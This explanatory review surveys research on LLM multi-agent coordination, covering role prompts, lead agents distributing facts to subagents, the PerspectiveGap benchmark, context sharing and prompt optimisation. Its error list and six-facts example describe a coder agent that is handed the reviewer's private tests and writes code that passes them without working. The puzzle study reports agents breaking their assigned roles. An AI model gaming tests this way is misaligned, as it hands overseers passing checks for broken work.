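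Pitre and colleagues also compared teams that answered the same questions and differed in only one respect. Giving the agents a way to look up documents reduced the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made groups switch back and forth between answers less often but did not reduce failures. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures either.

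The result for roles applies to debates and may not hold for teams whose agents have separate jobs. The effect of retrieval is easier to generalise, because a more orderly discussion can't make up for missing evidence.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes similar failures in teams estimating probabilities. When agents criticised each other's estimates, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. When they worked in sequence, later agents gave confident probabilities without checking whether earlier agents had found substantial evidence. The paper suggests that a developer may be able to predict the likely kind of failure from the team's configuration alone.

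### A team that kept strictly to its roles

Osama and colleagues compared agents that can overstep their roles with agents that can't. In the task, a logic puzzle, agents work out who lives in each of four houses and each house's colour, pet and drink. Three agents hold different clues. One has clues that link two facts about the same house, such as that Alice's house is red. Another has clues about neighbouring houses, and the third has clues that rule something out, such as that David does not live in the first house.

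The agents can't talk to each other. In each round, a language model acting as planner chooses an agent and a question, and the harness adds the agent's conclusions to a shared list of remaining possibilities. The planner sees that list but not the clues. All the agents know that Bob lives in the second house and Carol in the third. The third agent can therefore conclude that David lives in the fourth, which leaves the first for Alice. The first agent can conclude that the first house is red only after this.

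The harness counts the rounds since the last progress and stops when the count reaches a limit. A program also checks every conclusion against the clues that the agent was allowed to use. Role compliance is the share of conclusions that pass:

(checks − violations) / checks

The researchers tried language models with clues written either in plain language or in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language. They also tried ordinary logic programs that could draw only valid conclusions from their own clues.

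| Agents | Rounds | Rounds with progress | Role compliance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, plain-language clues | 48 | 13 | 89% | Yes |
| Language models, Prolog-style clues | 40 | 14 | 81% | Yes |
| Logic programs | 31 | 5 | 100% | No |

The team of logic programs obeyed its instructions perfectly and was the only team to fail. Its agents made no mistakes, but the planner kept asking similar questions whose answers added nothing. The language model agents sometimes broke their instructions by ruling out possibilities that their own clues did not exclude, which may have helped them get past the point where the logic programs got stuck. More formal wording did not make the language model agents keep to their roles any better.

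The percentages in the table mean little because they come from single runs on one puzzle. The failure is still instructive because the puzzle doesn't need a clever planner. A program that asked each agent about each house in turn should eventually solve it, provided that the agents can also apply the rule that no two houses share a value. The researchers did get the team with logic programs to a correct solution after adding Prolog-style prompts, a symbolic check of the planner's steps and a review of its plans. They call these variants exploratory, and we can't tell from one solved puzzle whether the wording or the checks made the difference.

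### Can developers prompt their way out?

An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly uses the term "prompting fallacy" for the belief that better wording can cure coordination failures. It argues that most failures blamed on bad prompts come from a mismatch between the task, the model and the way information flows through the team, and that prompting can't fix such system-level failures. The article is a practitioner's opinion and contains no measurements of its own.

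The claim that a more detailed specification repairs failures between agents is too strong as a general claim. Setting boundaries in the assignments could plausibly prevent duplicated searches, and ChatDev produced a few more working programs after its prompts were rewritten. But the strongest measured effects in this area came from giving agents something other than instructions. Access to documents halved the failure rate of debating agents, and PolicyGuide's graph of the procedure helped only when a separate model used it to guide the agents.

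Prompts and organisation are also harder to separate than the article suggests. Cemri and colleagues describe giving the chief executive the final say as a better role specification in one place and as a change to the workflow in another. Both descriptions are fair, since they changed who decides by changing the prompt. The shop's organisation consists entirely of prompt text, so a new rule about which agent reports to which would also reorganise the team.

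A developer can often find out how to repair a failure by repeating the job with one addition. For the gift card mistake, the developer could tell the coder that case matters for gift cards and leave the rules unchanged. If the coder then writes a correct repair, it was missing that fact, and the remedy is to make sure the coder receives such facts. The harness could do this without adding any rules, by searching the program for every feature that uses the changed function and attaching the list to the handoff. If the coder makes the same mistake again, a clearer instruction or a better test is more likely to help.

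General lists of failures may be too coarse for this kind of diagnosis. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a follow-up to the list of 14, uses software to derive categories from each team's own traces and accepts them only if independent annotators apply them consistently to traces set aside for testing. The original list remained a strong competitor in the paper's experiments. Still, the shop's developer would learn more from a category such as "the change affected another feature" than from "checking too little", because the more specific category indicates what the next handoff should contain.

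## Can a lead agent write the role prompts for the others?

A person wrote the shop's role prompts before the work began. In many current systems, a lead agent writes its subagents' instructions during the run, and so decides which facts each of them gets. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as harnesses that support this. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) describes such a team, made up of copies of the company's coding agent, Devin.

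*SemaClaw* (2026) calls the interface between a lead agent and a subagent "fundamentally a prompt". A subagent that starts with a fresh context window can learn what the user said only from that prompt. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives much the same advice on these prompts as Anthropic gives for its research system, and adds that each prompt should state the criteria for success and when to stop and report uncertainty. This advice covers the form of the prompt, but the lead agent still has to work out which facts the subagent needs.

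### Sorting facts among roles

*PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether models can write role prompts for other agents. The benchmark now covers 33 models and contains 110 scenarios from fields such as software, medicine and law. Each scenario describes a team of two to six roles and lists 7 to 13 pieces of information in random order. The model has to give each role exactly the pieces it needs. One piece is a distractor that no role needs. It is usually advice on writing prompts, such as using consistent tag names, which may help the model writing the prompts but is useless to an agent assigned to write code.

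Each scenario has two separate tasks. In the assignment task, the model lists the labels of the pieces each role should get. In the writing task, it writes the role prompts from the same pieces, and a program checks each prompt for the words and short phrases that distinguish one piece from the others. An answer passes only if every role has all the pieces it needs and no extra ones.

| Model | Assignment | Writing | Average |
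|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 35.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| All 33 models | 18.6% | 15.8% | 17.2% |

These pass rates make the prompts look worse than they are. One scenario has five roles and 12 pieces, so the model makes 60 yes-or-no decisions. If it got each one right 99% of the time, it would pass only 55% of the time. In the assignment task, Claude Opus 4.8 gave roles 95% of the pieces they needed, almost the same as GPT-5.5's 96%. But it handed out the distractor about three times in every four scenarios, and one such mistake is enough to fail. GPT-5.5 did so about once in 43 scenarios.

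Sun and colleagues also report an average "leakage rate" of 217.9%. The rate adds up the unnecessary pieces given to all roles in a scenario and counts each as 100%, so two for one role and three for another make 500%. The average model leaked about 2.2 pieces per scenario in the assignment task, while GPT-5.5, at 49.1%, leaked about one piece in every two scenarios. A low rate can mean that a model included too little. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked half as much as GPT-5.5, but it left out 36% of the pieces that roles needed.

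Nineteen of the 33 models were worse at keeping the pieces apart when they wrote prompts than when they assigned labels. GPT-5.4 is the clearest case. It handed out the distractor 0.5 times per scenario when it assigned labels and 1.7 times when it wrote prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it wrote prompts, going from about one distractor per scenario to one in every four scenarios.

Some of the apparent failures in writing may be scoring errors. When Claude Sonnet 5 moved from assigning to writing, the share of needed pieces that the scoring program found fell from 94% to 58%. The model may have left pieces out or reworded them in ways the program didn't recognise. People who checked 716 of the program's decisions agreed with 99.4% of them, so such errors are probably rare overall, but they could still be common for one model.

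Sun and colleagues describe five recurring errors:

- **Passing on distractors.** The lead agent gives subagents advice that was useful only to itself.
- **Giving one role's information to another.** A coder who receives the reviewer's private tests can write code that passes them without solving the problem.
- **Confusing who owns which file.** In some teams, one pair of agents writes `PLAN.md` and another writes `SOLUTION.md`, and models sent instructions for one file to the pair responsible for the other.
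- **Dropping shared background.** Depending on the team's structure, models left the background out of 12–39% of the prompts for agents that produce work, and 17–45% of those for reviewers.
- **Writing instructions that cannot help.** A model may put the order to read a file inside that file, or forbid something the subagent would never have considered.

Common prompting techniques gave inconsistent results. With a worked example, Gemini 3.5 Flash passed eight more of ten two-role scenarios, but two other small models still passed none. A private scratchpad for planning the assignment did not raise any of the three models' pass rates. More reasoning may not help either. GPT-5.5 passed 63% of 30 scenarios with medium reasoning effort and 53% with either low or high effort, a difference of only three scenarios.

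### Six facts for three agents

Suppose a lead agent has to write the prompts for the shop's planner, coder and reviewer, and knows six things about the discount repair.

| Fact | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount codes must work in uppercase and lowercase | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| Gift card codes must stay case-sensitive | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it |
| Nobody may merge after 5 p.m. | Needs it | | |
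| The command that runs a trial order | | Needs it | |
| A private list of spellings to test | | | Needs it |
| Prompts are clearer with headings | | | |

There are 18 decisions here, and nine of them should be "yes".

The harm a mistake does depends on which fact it concerns. If the lead agent gives the coder the private list, the coder can make the program accept only those spellings. The reviewer's tests then pass, but a customer who types `sprING10` still gets no discount. Telling the coder about the 5 p.m. deadline would be harmless, but either mistake would fail the scenario in *PerspectiveGap*.

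Omissions vary in the same way. If only the coder lacks the fact about gift cards, the reviewer can test for the problem and send the work back, which adds another round. If the reviewer lacks it too, the team may merge the mistake without noticing.

The right answer is also open to dispute. In one scenario by Sun and colleagues, the coder must keep its solution document short, but according to the answer key, the agent that reviews the document should not be told this rule. A sensible lead agent might include the rule so that the reviewer can check it, and would fail. The five researchers checked the answer keys themselves and did not measure whether outsiders would agree. They also never ran the subagents, so they don't know which errors would have spoiled the work.

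### Should each role know only what it needs?

The benchmark's premise conflicts with a well-known argument from Cognition. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) advised developers to share complete traces between agents, not just individual messages. In his example, a lead agent splits up the task of copying the game Flappy Bird. One subagent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the other builds a bird that moves wrongly. Sending both subagents the original request would not be enough, because earlier conversation and tool results may affect what the request means.

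Two subagents working at the same time can choose clashing visual styles even when they share a history, because neither sees what the other is doing. Yan concluded that every action involves implicit decisions and that a single agent should be the default.

In his later article, *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still recommends sharing as much context as possible, but reports that Cognition's code reviewer works best when it shares no context with the coder beforehand. The reviewer reads the changed lines and finds whatever else it needs in the code. Yan thinks this works better because a model picks up details less well in a long context, and because a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions is freer to question them, for example if the user asked for something insecure. The coder keeps the full context and uses it to decide which of the reviewer's complaints to act on.

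Yan says the reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58% of them severe. He gives no figures for a reviewer that shares the coder's context, so readers have to take his word for the comparison.

Full sharing works better in another of Cognition's arrangements, where a cheaper model does the work and consults a stronger one when it gets stuck. Cognition has the cheaper model pass on its whole context, because it might leave out something the stronger model needs if it chose what to share. Lead agents can also leave out what others need. Yan reports that they tend to give overly detailed orders even when they don't know the code well, and that they assume their subagents know things that only the lead agent knows. That assumption would explain why models in *PerspectiveGap* often drop shared background.

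Two experiments suggest that neither rule is right for every task. *When Context Hurts* (2026) gave teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents ten design tasks. Shared context helped on tasks that call for agreement on one solution but could hurt on others. *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) restricted what the lead agent sees when it answers a subagent's question, so that material from other subagents does not interfere. This raised accuracy by 17.2 percentage points with three subagents and 20.4 with five, in ten trials each. However, the second result concerns the lead agent's context, so it provides little evidence about how much context a subagent should get.

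Withholding the private list of spellings keeps the reviewer's check independent, but the shop has no such reason to withhold the fact about gift cards, which takes one sentence to state and could prevent an expensive mistake. The developer could therefore have the harness add all short facts about the task to every prompt and let the lead agent write only the rest. Putting facts that an agent must not see in a folder it can't open is safer than relying on the lead agent to leave them out of the prompt.

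### What another role costs

Sun and colleagues estimate the effort of writing and maintaining a team's prompts as

O(*m* + α*n*)

where *m* is the number of role prompts, *n* the number of handoffs with their own rules, and α the work of maintaining one handoff compared with one role prompt. The O means that effort grows roughly in proportion to the expression in brackets.

The shop has three role prompts and four handoffs: planner to coder, coder to reviewer, reviewer back to coder with faults, and reviewer to planner with an approval. With an invented α of ½, the effort is 3 + ½ × 4 = 5 units. Adding a security expert who exchanges work with each of the other three would add one prompt and six handoffs, raising the total to 9. If each of *m* roles hands work to every other, the number of handoffs *n* is *m*(*m* − 1), so three roles have 6 handoffs and six roles have 30.

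The benefit, by contrast, depends on how often the team uses each role. Sun and colleagues therefore favour loops in which one agent produces something and another criticises it, because the team can reuse the same two prompts for many rounds. They call this "Prompt Economy".

The argument is plausible, but they have not measured α or tested the formula. It also leaves out the cost of running the agents, which rises with every round. If a lead agent writes the prompts, the developer's main task is checking them. With *m* roles and *k* facts there are *mk* decisions to check, so even the shop's small case has 18.

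### Generating roles during the run

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further than most products in letting the lead agent create roles. The lead agent cannot do any of the work itself. For each piece of work, it specifies a new subagent's instruction, context, tools and model.

With Gemini 3 Flash, this system answered 80.0% of the questions in GAIA, a test that requires several steps and tools, while the best competing system on the same model answered 66.1%. But with DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 76% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while a simple competitor called Mini-SWE solved 84%. These tests compare whole systems, so they don't show how much the generated prompts contributed.

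Ding and colleagues found that roles worked better when people had defined them in advance. They built 166 office tasks, each with a reference plan showing whether to delegate and to whom. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, a lead agent did best when it could choose from specialists such as a financial analyst and a report builder. It delegated too little with general-purpose subagents and too much when it had to call a planner first.

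Delegation usually raised costs. It improved the performance of most of the open models but worsened that of the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. The best score on the overall index was 24.6%, which is better than it sounds because the index multiplies agreement with the reference plan by a comparison with a single agent, in which a tie counts as 50%. A lead agent that followed the plan perfectly but only matched the single agent would score 50%.

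A system can also replace a role prompt during the run. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) proposes a design in which agents check each other's output against the requirements of each role. If an agent keeps failing or doesn't respond, another model starts a replacement with a refined role description. When the researchers randomly replaced, deleted or shuffled parts of the agents' prompts, the system's accuracy on a set of programming tasks fell from 75% to 65%, while MetaGPT's fell from 71% to 22%. This is weak evidence about how well the design handles the mistakes lead agents usually make, because scrambled text is easier to notice than a clear prompt that lacks one fact.

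### Finding the prompt to blame

To improve role prompts automatically, software has to decide which agent caused a failure. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Temporal and Structural Credit Assignment in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Prompt Optimization*, do this for teams whose agents discuss a question over several rounds. A language model scores agent *i* in round *t* in two ways: *q*ᵢₜ for the quality of its answer, and *p*ᵢₜ for its contribution to the group. With a weight λ between 0 and 1, the agent's credit over *R* rounds is

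*C*ᵢ = (1/*R*) Σₜ [λ*q*ᵢₜ + (1 − λ)*p*ᵢₜ]

In the experiments, Li and colleagues used a simpler version based on final answers. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A model that knows the correct answer scores each agent's final answer from 0 to 5 and, if it is wrong, picks one of eight causes, such as misreading the question.
2. Software selects the two agents with the worst record.
3. A model summarises the recurring faults of each.
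4. A model rewrites those two role prompts, under orders not to assume that the original was right.

The other role prompts stay the same. The software then rewrites each prompt that summarises one round for the next if that prompt lost a correct answer too often.

For comparison, the researchers used DSPy MIPRO, a 2024 method that searches for better instructions and examples for each agent without diagnosing which agent failed. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of multiple-choice questions and two team designs.

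| Model | Accuracy with original prompts | Gain with MIPRO | Gain with credit assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.7% | 1.9 points | 3.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.1% | 0.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Gemma 7B | 20.6% | 2.6 points | 4.0 points |

Li and colleagues write that their method improved accuracy consistently, but it lowered accuracy in 4 of the 24 combinations and did worse than MIPRO in 6. It also starts from prompts that MIPRO has already optimised, so its prompts get more optimisation than MIPRO's. The gains on Gemma need particular caution because some of them may come from stating the answer more clearly. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and Gemma scored less than that because answers without a readable letter count as wrong.

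It is easy to tell which agent made a mistake in these teams because every agent answers the same question. It would be harder in the shop, where the coder's program might fail because the lead agent never told the coder about gift cards. A judge that saw only the program would blame the coder, and the rewritten prompt might add an instruction to reason more carefully. The rewriting instructions also forbid adding facts about the task, so the new prompt could not include the missing information about gift cards.

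If the lead agent distributes facts badly, rewriting its own prompt may help more than rewriting the other agents' prompts. Ruan and colleagues had a model edit the lead agent's prompt over several rounds after studying its runs, including their results and costs. This raised accuracy on GAIA by 3.0 percentage points, or five of 165 questions, and cut the average cost by 18.5%. Training the lead agent on examples of good delegation raised accuracy by 11.5 points.
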